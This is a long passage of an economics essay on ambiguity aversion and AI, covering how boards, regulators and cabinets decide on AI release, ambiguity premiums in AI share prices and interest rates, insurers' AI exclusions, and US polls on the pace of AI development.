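A company board deciding on an AI release most closely resembles the groups in the discussion experiments. Directors argue face to face, share in the outcome and have good reasons to persuade each other. These conditions should moderate strong attitudes to unknown odds, including a preference for them. But the people a disaster would hurt most are not on the board, and directors may worry less about those people's judgment than a minister worries about voters'.

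The head of a regulatory agency is more like the delegates in Jena, because both decide for people who have no say. After an accident, investigators could show which warnings the agency had ignored, but not what the true probability had been. That is a strong reason to avoid unknown odds in public, even for someone who would accept them in private. A regulator's caution about AI may therefore reflect fear of blame more than personal dislike of ambiguity. Comparing what officials recommend in confidence with what they do in public would help to separate the two motives.

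Cabinets debate in private and answer for the result in public, so both forces apply. Suppose three ministers use the smooth model to decide whether to release the AI system, with *a* equal to 0.004, 0.006 and 0.02. Release beats delay when *a* is below about 0.0076, so the cabinet votes two to one for release, however strongly the third minister objects. If fear of blame makes the second minister choose as if *a* were 0.008, the cabinet delays, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. If there is a careless rival, the same fear could favour release, because voters might blame ministers more for falling behind than for moving too fast. People who fear blame favour whichever choice is easier to defend, which in the laboratory was always the bet with known odds.

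At a treaty conference, delegates also decide for people at home, but any country can refuse to sign. Brunette and colleagues found that a unanimity rule did not make students more averse to ambiguity and that groups usually reached agreement. On the seventh of the ten choices, 70% of groups disagreed in the first round, and 10% still disagreed by the fifth. But the students lost no money by failing to agree, because the computer then paid them for a different question. If countries fail to agree on limits for AI, companies can keep developing it, so a delegate who holds out for a stricter treaty because the odds are unknown may end up with no limits.

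## Asset prices: do investors demand a premium for ambiguity, and do AI stocks show one?

Investors put a price on unknown odds every time they buy a share. Suppose that shares in an AI company will be worth $300 if its technology succeeds and $50 if it fails, and that forecasts of the chance of success run from 30% to 70%. Ignoring risk aversion and interest, an investor who settles on 50% would pay up to $175. An investor who follows the maxmin rule would use the lowest forecast, 30%, and pay at most 0.3 × $300 + 0.7 × $50 = $125. If the true chance is 50%, anyone who buys at $125 earns 40% on average. This extra return is the ambiguity premium.

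AI shares are expensive relative to the dividends they pay, although ambiguity aversion should make them cheaper. Either investors tolerate the ambiguity or something else outweighs their aversion to it.

### How ambiguity enters returns

*Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (Chen and Epstein, 2002) applies the maxmin rule to investors who trade continuously, and shows that an asset's return above the risk-free rate (the interest on a safe loan) is the sum of a risk premium and an ambiguity premium. The ambiguity premium could help explain why shares have returned so much more than safe loans. Risk alone explains the gap only if investors are implausibly risk-averse, but they can be less risk-averse if part of the gap pays them for ambiguity. Ambiguity may also explain why people in many countries own so few foreign shares, since foreign companies are harder for them to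 judge.

Fan, He and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*, calculated how much ambiguity affects asset prices. Investors in their model do not know the economy's average growth rate and weigh the worst forecast against the best, as in the alpha-maxmin rule. US consumption per person grew by an average of 2.31% a year between 1933 and 2022, but even with 90 years of data, the margin of error is almost 0.6 percentage points. The model's investors therefore consider any average from about 1.7% to 2.9%.

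Investors who judge only by the worst-case forecast expect a poorer future, so they want to save more and accept a lower rate on safe loans. They also expect companies' income to grow slowly, so they pay less for shares than they would at the same interest rate with the average forecast. If growth then matches the average forecast, shares return about 0.57 percentage points a year more, relative to safe loans, than risk alone would justify.

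Whether share prices rise or fall overall depends on risk aversion, written as γ (gamma). If γ is 2, someone whose consumption falls by 1% values an extra dollar about 2% more. The table applies Fan and colleagues' formulas to a share in the whole economy's income and compares investors who judge by the worst case with investors who are sure of the average.

| γ | Risk-free rate | Ambiguity premium | Total return on shares | Share price |
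|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.29 points | +0.57 points | +0.29 points | −3% |
| 1 | −0.57 | +0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.14 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +5% |
| 5 | −2.86 | +0.57 | −2.29 | +14% |

Most estimates of γ lie between 1 and 10. In that range, ambiguity about the whole economy raises both share prices and the ambiguity premium, because investors who fear a poor future bid up anything that lets them save. Ambiguity about a single company hardly affects the risk-free rate, so investors who want a higher return pay less for its shares, as in the opening example. AI creates both kinds of ambiguity, since nobody knows which companies will profit or how fast the economy will grow.

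The premium in this model is small. Fan and colleagues try to match a historical gap of 3.9 percentage points a year between the returns on shares and safe loans. Without ambiguity, γ must be about 36 to produce this gap. Even if the range of growth rates were three times as wide and investors judged only by the worst rate, γ would have to be about 20. The model also makes share prices much too stable, with a volatility of 4.4% a year compared with an actual 18%.

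A more basic difficulty is that prices alone cannot identify ambiguity aversion, because prices in this model are exactly what they would be if investors were certain of a single, pessimistic growth rate. Chen and Epstein faced the same problem and answered that ambiguity aversion also explains behaviour outside the market, such as bets on urns, while theorists add a mistaken belief about growth just to explain prices. This defence is reasonable, but it means that some of the evidence for ambiguity aversion has to come from outside asset prices.

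Chen and Epstein also considered whether ambiguity fades as investors learn. It does if every draw comes from the same urn, but it need not if each draw comes from a new urn with its own unknown mix. AI shares may be closer to the second case, because profits from one generation of models are a poor predictor of profits from the next.

### Estimates from market data

Collard, Mukerji and colleagues (2018), in *Ambiguity and the historical equity premium*, matched actual returns much more closely by letting ambiguity change over time. Their investor follows the smooth model and does not know how long good and bad spells in the economy last. After a bad shock that follows several normal ones, the investor acts as if the slump were deeper and more persistent than the data imply. A good shock has the opposite effect, so investors demand a higher premium in recessions.

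Collard and colleagues chose the degree of ambiguity aversion to match only the average US risk-free rate. Their model then reproduced much of the average level of share returns from 1978 to 2011 and much of how those returns changed over time. This is a fair test because they did not fit the model to those returns. But they observed neither the ambiguity nor the aversion directly, so investors who were too pessimistic in recessions could have produced similar prices.

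*Asset pricing and ambiguity* (Brenner and Izhakian, 2018) estimates ambiguity from share prices, separately from investors' attitude to it, and finds that it affects the returns investors expect. The measure is based on how much the probabilities of different returns vary over time. But changing probabilities are not necessarily unknown, since a trader might have a good idea of how they change. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. An early draft (Izhakian and Brenner, 2011) reported that ambiguity consistently lowered returns, which is the opposite of a premium, unless it only means that prices fell when ambiguity rose.

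Whether ambiguity raises or lowers an asset's price can depend on who is trading. Augustin and Izhakian (2017), in *Ambiguity, Volatility, and Credit Risk*, studied credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. A buyer who dislikes ambiguity offers less for the contract, while a seller who dislikes it asks for more. They found that ambiguity lowered the price, and concluded that buyers' decisions set it. The effect was about as large as that of risk.

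Share prices also depend on who takes part in the market. The maxmin investor from the opening example buys AI shares below $125 and bets against them only above $225, their value if the chance of success is 70%. This investor stays out at any price in between. If enough ambiguity-neutral investors remain, the price can be $175, with no ambiguity premium. The Dutch surveys give this some support, although Dimmock and colleagues found only a weak link between ambiguity aversion and share ownership. The people who set share prices may therefore be less averse to ambiguity than the public.

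Investors' attitudes to ambiguity may also change with the outlook. *Narrative Ambiguity Matters*, published in *Management Science*, finds that a measure of ambiguity derived from economic news articles predicts later stock market returns in several countries. Investors were generally averse to ambiguity but tolerated it when losses were likely, as people do in the laboratory. News about technology, energy and consumption was among the main sources of the predictions. An ambiguity premium on AI shares could therefore shrink when investors expect a crash.

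### High prices and high returns

Economists use "AI premium" to mean either a high price relative to dividends or a high return. In the opening example, ambiguity aversion lowers the price from $175 to $125 but raises the average return from zero to 40%. A company can have both a high price and high returns only if its income keeps growing quickly or investors keep becoming more optimistic.

Yale University's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens reveals how the technology is transforming* (2026) describes how Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski studied tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write. Their data cover about 2% of the world's AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured how fast AI use grew each week and which companies' shares tended to rise with it. The shares most sensitive to AI use earned about 0.64% a week more than the least sensitive, and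 the gains extended to retailers and manufacturers.

That compounds to about 39% a year, or ten times the historical gap between shares and safe loans. The earlier estimates do not suggest that investors demand so much for bearing ambiguity. More likely, good news about AI kept surprising them. In the opening example, a neutral investor whose estimate of the chance of success rises from 50% to 60% values the shares at $200 instead of $175, a gain of 14% without any premium. Little more than two years of data from a period of rapid growth in AI are not enough to separate such surprises from a reward investors expected in advance.

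Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, covers a longer period, from 2009 to 2024, and measures exposure by how often managers and analysts used AI terms in conference calls. When companies are weighted by size, stocks in the most exposed tenth returned between 0.67% and 0.99% a month more than the least exposed, after allowing for standard risk factors. When companies are weighted equally, the most exposed stocks returned less.

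Shen attributes the difference to two opposing forces. Small companies that are starting to use AI gain when the technology advances, and investors accept lower returns to share in those gains. Large companies that already depend on AI have more to lose from new rules, so investors demand higher returns. The reactions to two events fit this account. In the ten days after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed the least exposed fifth by 1.49%. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the most exposed fifth underperformed the least exposed by 1.84%. The first gap shrank when Shen left out small companies, and the second shrank when Shen left out large ones.

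Shen also estimated expected returns from option prices, which reflect what investors expect before any surprises. For large companies, the gap was still 0.45–0.73% a month. These estimates are better evidence of a premium than past returns. However, another method, designed to correct for missing risk factors, gave mostly insignificant results.

The premium on large companies could partly compensate investors for ambiguity, because they can hardly assign odds to rules that governments have not written. But Shen's model produces the same pattern with investors who have ordinary risk aversion and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

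### Why AI shares might be expensive

One explanation for high prices is that AI shares are insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an economy with a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by half. Ordinary investors' share of output halves, so their consumption falls by a quarter. They cannot buy stakes in private AI companies, but they can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple in a singularity. With a γ of 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them after the singularity as before it, so they pay a lot for shares that do well then.

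| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 × dividends | 9.8 × dividends |
| 0.5% | 15.5 × dividends | 11.1 × dividends |
| 1% | 26.5 × dividends | 13.3 × dividends |

AI agents wrote the paper, except for a preface and most of an appendix, and Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and the tests. The table illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate how much of the actual price comes from insurance. If a fifth of singularities caused human extinction, the price of AI shares at a 1% yearly chance of a singularity would fall to 20.5 times dividends, because the shares provide no insurance against a singularity that nobody survives.

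Investors in this model know the odds, but ambiguity aversion would strengthen the effect. A singularity makes them poorer, so their worst forecast is the one that gives it the highest probability. Maxmin investors who cannot rule out a 1% yearly chance pay 26.5 times dividends, while investors certain that the chance is 0.5% pay 15.5 times. The maxmin investor in the opening example paid less for AI shares because the shares were their only stake in AI. People who also stand to lose their income to AI may pay more.

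If AI shares serve as insurance against a singularity, investors should accept lower returns on them in years without one. With the yearly chance of a singularity constant at 1%, AI shares would return about 5.8% in such a year and other shares about 9.7%. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski instead found that AI shares returned more, as did Shen for large companies. High returns could still fit the insurance explanation if investors were becoming more afraid of a singularity, since a rise in the yearly chance from 0.5% to 1% increases the price of AI shares by 71%. But such returns could not continue for long without the fear becoming extreme.

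Chen's model also suggests why people who aren't averse to ambiguity might want to block AI. In one example, a household with a γ of 10 would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to prevent a singularity, even though any singularity that humanity survived would have a 70% chance of making the household richer. The household would accept the technology if it could buy stakes in private AI companies. In the preface, Chen concedes that the general version of this result is wrong as written and holds only if there is no extinction risk.

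Prices may also be high because AI companies own growth options, meaning opportunities to expand that they can decline. Suppose a data centre costs $100 to build and will be worth either $150 or $50, with equal odds. If the company can find out which before building, the opportunity is worth 0.5 × $50, or $25. If the two values were $200 and $0, with the same average, the opportunity would be worth $50, because the possible gain would double and the company could still avoid the loss.

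The wide range of possible outcomes from AI makes growth options valuable, but uncertainty about the odds of those outcomes does not. If the chance of the $200 outcome could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a maxmin investor would assume 30% and value the opportunity at only $30. Shen found that growth options explain part, but not all, of the higher returns on AI-exposed companies.

### Newspaper coverage of AI uncertainty

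If investors dislike uncertainty about AI but like its prospects, news about AI should push share prices in both directions. *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) tries to separate the two effects. Its AI Uncertainty Index measures how often 20 news outlets publish articles that mention AI, the economy and uncertainty together. The index jumped after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It has almost no correlation with the VIX, a standard measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing.

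Reyes used monthly data from 2016 to April 2025 to estimate how a typical shock to the index affects the US economy. When the estimate relied on the months with the highest readings, the shock raised the S&P 500 by about 0.6%. Reyes suspected that optimism about AI caused the rise, so he or she removed the part of the index that followed the general volume of economic news about AI. A shock to the remainder, which Reyes calls "pure" AI uncertainty, lowered the S&P 500.

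| | Effect of a typical shock to "pure" AI uncertainty |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Fell 1.1% at once and was still lower after three years |
| Hours worked | Fell almost 0.2%, then recovered within about ten months |
| Wages | Fell 0.1% at first and almost 0.2% later |
| Employment | Fell about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from no change |
| Industrial production | Fell about 0.2%, then gradually recovered |

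Reyes suggests that wages fall because workers cannot tell which of their skills will keep their value, which weakens their case for higher pay. Ambiguity-averse workers would be especially reluctant to leave a secure job in these conditions.

The estimates are fragile. The general volume of AI news explains 99% of the index, so the "pure" shocks come from the remaining 1%. Reyes reports 68% confidence bands, which are much narrower than the usual 90% or 95% bands. The search terms include "risk" and "volatility" as well as "ambiguity", so the index doesn't separate ambiguity from risk. The fall in share prices might therefore come from ordinary risk aversion, or from companies postponing investment until they know more.

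### What interest rates can reveal about AI

Interest rates might seem a better guide, since they depend on how fast people expect their incomes to grow. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them, so both expectations should raise rates. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that low rates therefore showed that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

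Ambiguity aversion weakens this argument. In Fan and colleagues' model, faster expected growth raises the risk-free rate, but investors who dislike ambiguity act on a lower growth rate than the average forecast. Suppose γ is 2 and people need 1% a year to make up for their impatience. If everyone is sure that growth will be 2%, the risk-free rate is about 1% + 2 × 2%, or 5%. Now suppose AI makes growth forecasts diverge to 1%, 2% and 12%.

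| Growth forecasts | Average forecast | Rate with neutral investors | Rate with maxmin investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 1%, 2% or 12% | 5% | About 10.5% | 3% |

The average forecast has more than doubled, but if investors follow the maxmin rule, the rate falls because they save as if growth will be 1%. An economist who saw only the lower rate might conclude that investors had dismissed fast growth.

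Ambiguity has to be large to keep a big rise in expected growth from showing up in interest rates. With a γ of 2, the historical ambiguity about growth lowers the rate by only 1.1 points, enough to offset a rise in expected growth of about 0.6 points a year. For ambiguity to offset growth on the scale of an industrial revolution, investors must take seriously a forecast in which AI adds almost nothing to their own incomes.

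The risk of being displaced by AI can lower interest rates even when investors know the odds. In Chen's model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, with no risk of extinction, reduces the risk-free rate by about two percentage points, because people save to protect themselves against a fall in their consumption. Low rates could therefore mean that investors doubt transformative AI, that they expect other people to get the gains, or that they cannot rule this out. Doubt is the least likely explanation, because investors who expected little from AI would have no reason to pay such high prices for AI shares.

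## Insurance: what underwriters do when they cannot price AI losses

Unknown odds should matter more to an insurer that covers a business against AI losses than to an investor who buys AI shares. The investor profits if the technology does better than they expected, while the insurer can never gain more than the premium and may have to pay out far more.

A premium covers the expected loss (the chance of a claim multiplied by its size), a loading for expenses and profit, and the cost of the capital the insurer holds to survive a year with many claims. Dietz and Walker (2017) modelled how ambiguity affects this capital cost. Their insurer maximizes profit but must keep its risk of ruin low, and it considers the whole range of estimates of that risk. They call the resulting extra price an ambiguity load.

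Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 homes against a loss of $100,000 each. It wants enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, and each dollar of capital it holds beyond the expected claims costs it ten cents a year. Its costs per home, excluding expenses and profit, are as follows.

| Yearly chance of a loss | Expected loss | Claims it must be able to pay | Cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
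| Known to be 1.25% | $1,250 | 22 | $95 |
| Between 0.5% and 2%, averaging 1.25% | $1,250 | 32 | $195 |
| Known to be 1.25%, but all homes are hit together | $1,250 | 1,000 | $9,875 |

In the second row, the insurer calculates the expected loss from the average forecast and its capital from the worst forecast. Ambiguity raises the price by $100, or about 7%. In the third row, the odds are known, but the price is more than eight times as high as in the first because the insurer has to be ready to pay for every home at once.

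### What underwriters charge for unknown odds

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked professional actuaries and other economically trained people to set prices both as buyers and as sellers of insurance. When losses were unlikely, both sides disliked ambiguity, so sellers asked more and buyers offered more when the probability of loss was ambiguous. This dislike faded as losses became more likely, and buyers came to prefer ambiguity when a loss was very likely. Sellers were more averse to ambiguity than buyers.

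That last result matters because ambiguity need not stop people from trading. Suppose forecasts of the chance of a $1 million claim run from 0.5% to 2%. An insurer that follows the maxmin rule asks for at least $20,000, and a client who does the same will pay up to $20,000, because 2% is the worst case for both. But a client who goes by the average forecast will pay only $12,500, plus something for ordinary risk aversion. Cover disappears if insurers are sufficiently more averse to ambiguity than their clients, or consider a wider range of probabilities.

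In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros found that actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) were all averse to ambiguity, and that concern about insolvency seemed to influence their prices. Kunreuther, Meszaros and colleagues also found, in *Ambiguity and underwriter decision processes* (1995), that underwriters asked for higher premiums when the odds were unknown.

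Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, measured the surcharge for ambiguity. Eighty US insurance professionals, most of them actuaries, priced cover for 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane damage of $100,000. Two modelling firms estimated the probability of damage. They either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%.

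| Forecasts | Average premium | Median premium | Expected loss at the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both firms say 0.5–2% | $1,596 | $1,500 | $1,250 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 | $1,250 |

Cabantous and colleagues report that insurers charged 25% more for imprecise forecasts and 30% more for conflicting ones, based on geometric mean premiums, which reduce the influence of a few very high quotes. These figures overstate insurers' aversion to ambiguity. The precise forecast was 1%, the geometric mean of the 0.5% and 2% used in the ambiguous forecasts. But expected claims depend on the ordinary average, which is 1.25%, so an insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would also charge 25% more.

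To correct for this, the paper subtracts the expected loss from each premium, but it uses $1,125 instead of the correct $1,250. With the correct figure, insurers on average added $632 to the expected loss when the odds were known, $857 when they were imprecise and $823 when the firms disagreed. The surcharge for ambiguity is about $200, or roughly 16% of the expected loss. The medians suggest a larger surcharge when the firms disagreed. Participants were told to leave out the cost of capital, so the surcharge should come on top of any ambiguity load of the kind Dietz and Walker describe.

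Insurers charged about 4.5% more when two forecasting firms gave conflicting estimates than when the firms agreed on an imprecise range, but that gap could be due to chance. For house fires, they charged 8% less for conflict. Their views of the forecasters also varied by hazard. When the firms disagreed about fires, 44% of insurers thought at least one had not done its work well, compared with 15% when the firms agreed. For hurricanes, 52% saw something unusual in a shared, precise estimate of 1%, compared with 32% for a shared range. Underwriters who think AI is more like hurricanes than fires may therefore distrust forecasters who offer a single number.

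### How insurers are writing AI out of their policies

Most business policies were written before generative AI spread and don't mention it, so they generally cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. In November 2025, InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to restrict this cover. W.R. Berkley's wording, the broadest, removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its protection because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

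In January 2026, standard exclusions became available from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose policy wording much of the US industry uses. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them, all for commercial general liability policies:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if they arise from generative AI;
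- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. It cites a report in The Information that state commissioners approved over 80% of the requests. Insurers have also filed exclusions for errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and for policies that protect directors. Some insurers still cover AI losses but cap them at a small fraction of the policy's limit. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

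Insurers with permission to exclude AI may choose not to. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and a lawyer quoted by Jergler expects that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the new wording until policies come up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not address AI.

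There is a small market for explicit AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed target. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for AI errors and regulatory violations, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million to clients whose AI agents pass an audit and quarterly tests. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its products.

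These sums are small compared with the largest claims. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

### A loss history without a denominator

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, October 2026) reports a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that only use AI, the typical clients of an insurance broker, barely appear in the study. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* counts more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. The lawsuit counts can differ this much because nobody has settled which cases to include.

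To calculate a claim frequency from either count, an actuary would also need to know how many businesses were using AI, for what, and for how long. The small number of claims so far is only mildly reassuring. An insurer that covered 1,000 AI users for a year without a claim could not rule out a yearly claim rate of 0.3%, because at that rate a claim-free year would still happen about 5% of the time.

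The size of a typical loss is also unclear. CSIS lists cases in which AI produced false content or imitated a person. The losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because AI companies restrict access to their strongest models.

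### Other reasons to withdraw

All this looks like ambiguity aversion, but insurers could have withdrawn for at least five other reasons.

The strongest is that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of clients on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Losses that strike together are very expensive to cover even when everyone knows the odds, as the third row of the first table shows. The risk of simultaneous losses also explains the low limits on AI policies better than ambiguity aversion does. An insurer that followed the maxmin rule and had no fear of ruin would sell $1 billion of cover at the same rate per dollar as $25 million.

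Ambiguity makes the problem worse. An insurer that is sure a joint loss will happen less than once in 200 years meets the survival rule in the example without any extra capital. An insurer that cannot rule out a rate of once in 150 years needs enough capital to pay every client.

Clients may also know more than insurers about how they use AI. Suppose half of them have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss and the other half a 9% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. To break even, it has to charge everyone $50,000, which may drive away the safer clients. If they leave, it has to charge $90,000, and the safer clients go without cover even though the insurer knew the average risk exactly. CSIS regards this information gap as the most basic obstacle. Yet IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes an industry member who could not confirm that insurers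 routinely consider clients' AI governance, which would be odd if insurers' main fear were better-informed clients.

Unclear law is harder to separate from ambiguity, because insurers that don't know how courts will rule also don't know the odds of a loss. Anthropic's settlement left open whether AI companies may train on copyrighted text without permission. A Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Insurers can therefore be unsure both whether a client will lose a case and whether the policy covers the claim.

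An insurer might also exclude AI because its reinsurer refuses to cover it. That refusal also needs explaining, and the reinsurer may be ambiguity averse itself, as the reinsurers in the earlier survey were.

Finally, insurers can profit from exclusions. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on them, says that after the first data breaches, insurers decided to exclude cyber losses and create a new kind of product, and that they are now doing the same with AI. Clients who used to get AI cover as part of a general policy will have to pay for it separately.

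Individual underwriters also have motives of their own. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a reply to the research on insurers' prices, stresses the organisational setting in which managers take risks. An underwriter might lose their job for covering AI and being wrong, but is unlikely to lose it for excluding AI. The Jena students became more cautious when they chose for others, which suggests that these motives could matter.

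### What would bring cover back

These explanations predict different conditions for the return of cover, and three of CSIS's four proposals each suit one of them.

| Reason for withdrawal | What should bring cover back | Matching CSIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Data that narrow the forecasts, even if their average stays the same | A national database of AI incidents |
| Losses that strike many clients at once | A ceiling on insurers' combined losses | A federal backstop for catastrophes |
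| Better-informed clients | Audits that insurers trust | Licensed organisations that verify AI systems |
| Unclear law | Court rulings and statutes | None |
| Reinsurers' terms | New reinsurance contracts | None |
| Selling AI cover separately | Nothing; the same insurers soon offer AI policies | None |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would run the database, which would be modeled on the scheme through which pilots report near misses anonymously. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily, and the law would require them to report severe ones. The backstop would work like US nuclear insurance, with a layer of private cover, then a pool funded by the whole industry, then the government. Finally, CSIS proposes a working group of state and federal officials, which would recommend how broad exclusions should be and make insurers declare whether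 each policy covers AI.

Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the paper. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI will be uninsurable are exaggerated, since existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialised market is growing. CSIS replies that its proposals would speed up that market, and that a backstop would cost nothing if it were not needed.

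Cyber insurance offers a partial test of whether ambiguity aversion limits coverage. It began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits, and became a large market after breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers years of losses to study. According to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS discusses, insurers never learned to check their clients' security properly. The market grew anyway, so it can't have been small because clients knew more about their own risks than insurers did. This history fits ambiguity aversion, but it also fits insurers who needed data to avoid charging too little.

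A cleaner test would repeat the experiment by Cabantous and colleagues with AI losses. Underwriters would price two risks with the same average forecast, capital requirement and audited clients, but different ranges of forecasts. Any extra charge for the wider range would be due to ambiguity. Real markets might offer a similar comparison if two AI products relied on the same model but one had a much longer claims record.

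### Pricing disasters that have not happened

An incident database cannot contain a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that underwriters price imagined catastrophes. They divide catastrophes into observed ones, imagined ones, and those that "God alone knows". The last group goes beyond ambiguity in the usual sense, because people cannot yet name the outcomes, let alone estimate their odds.

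Their precedent is a question that the US terrorism insurance programme put to insurers. A car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with a given wind speed and direction, and each insurer has to estimate its losses. For AI, the process would run in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars.
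2. Underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. They also revise their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and starts on another.

If underwriters think an event would happen once in 200 years and cost $2 billion, it adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. Analysts who rely on past losses and have only a 20% chance of thinking of the event underestimate the expected yearly loss by $8 million on average. Carpenter and colleagues also hope detailed stories will restrain excessive fear, because an underwriter has to consider each step and where someone could have prevented the loss.

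The terrorism precedent only partly supports this. There, insurers are mainly asked what an attack would cost, which they can estimate from their own policies. The frequency of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate. The model allows for mistaken estimates but assumes that the errors average out to zero. If all underwriters share a mistaken belief, more rounds will not reveal it without real events to correct it.

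The method could also make insurers more cautious. Each new kind of catastrophe adds to the total, and a single combined figure hides how much the underwriters disagreed. Publishing each underwriter's estimates would show whether they converged from one round to the next. If they did not, an ambiguity-averse insurer would have more kinds of disaster to exclude from coverage.

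## Public attitudes: worry, support for slowing down, and everyday use

Insurers that dislike unknown odds can exclude AI from their policies, but members of the public cannot opt out of transformative AI. They can tell pollsters how fast they want it to develop and choose which AI tools to use.

If the public is averse to ambiguity, support for slowing down should grow as experts disagree more, even if their average estimate stays the same. People should prefer a tool whose mistakes they know to a new and more powerful system. They should also be less cautious on subjects where they feel competent, as they are when betting on politics or football.

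### How many people want AI to slow down

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press news agency and NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll asked whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar Pew Research Center question about how fast AI is advancing, for which Pew recorded "not sure" as a separate answer.

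| Poll of US adults | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in that poll took a position. If opinion did not change between the two polls, the people who were unsure in February mostly said "about right" or "too slow" when they had to choose. Ambiguity aversion would instead suggest that people with no firm view prefer to slow down. But seven months passed between the polls, and the questions were not identical.

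Other US polls give different totals. YouGov (2026) found in mid-May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, its next poll on the subject found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought so. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

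*AIMS*, a nationally representative US survey, found that Americans' sense of threat from AI rose between 2021 and 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that support for slowing advanced AI was already widespread by then.

Competition from other countries does not seem to weaken this support much. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The regulator in the running example released the system once a careless rival seemed likely enough. Most voters either do not expect delay to be that dangerous or do not weigh the choice that way.

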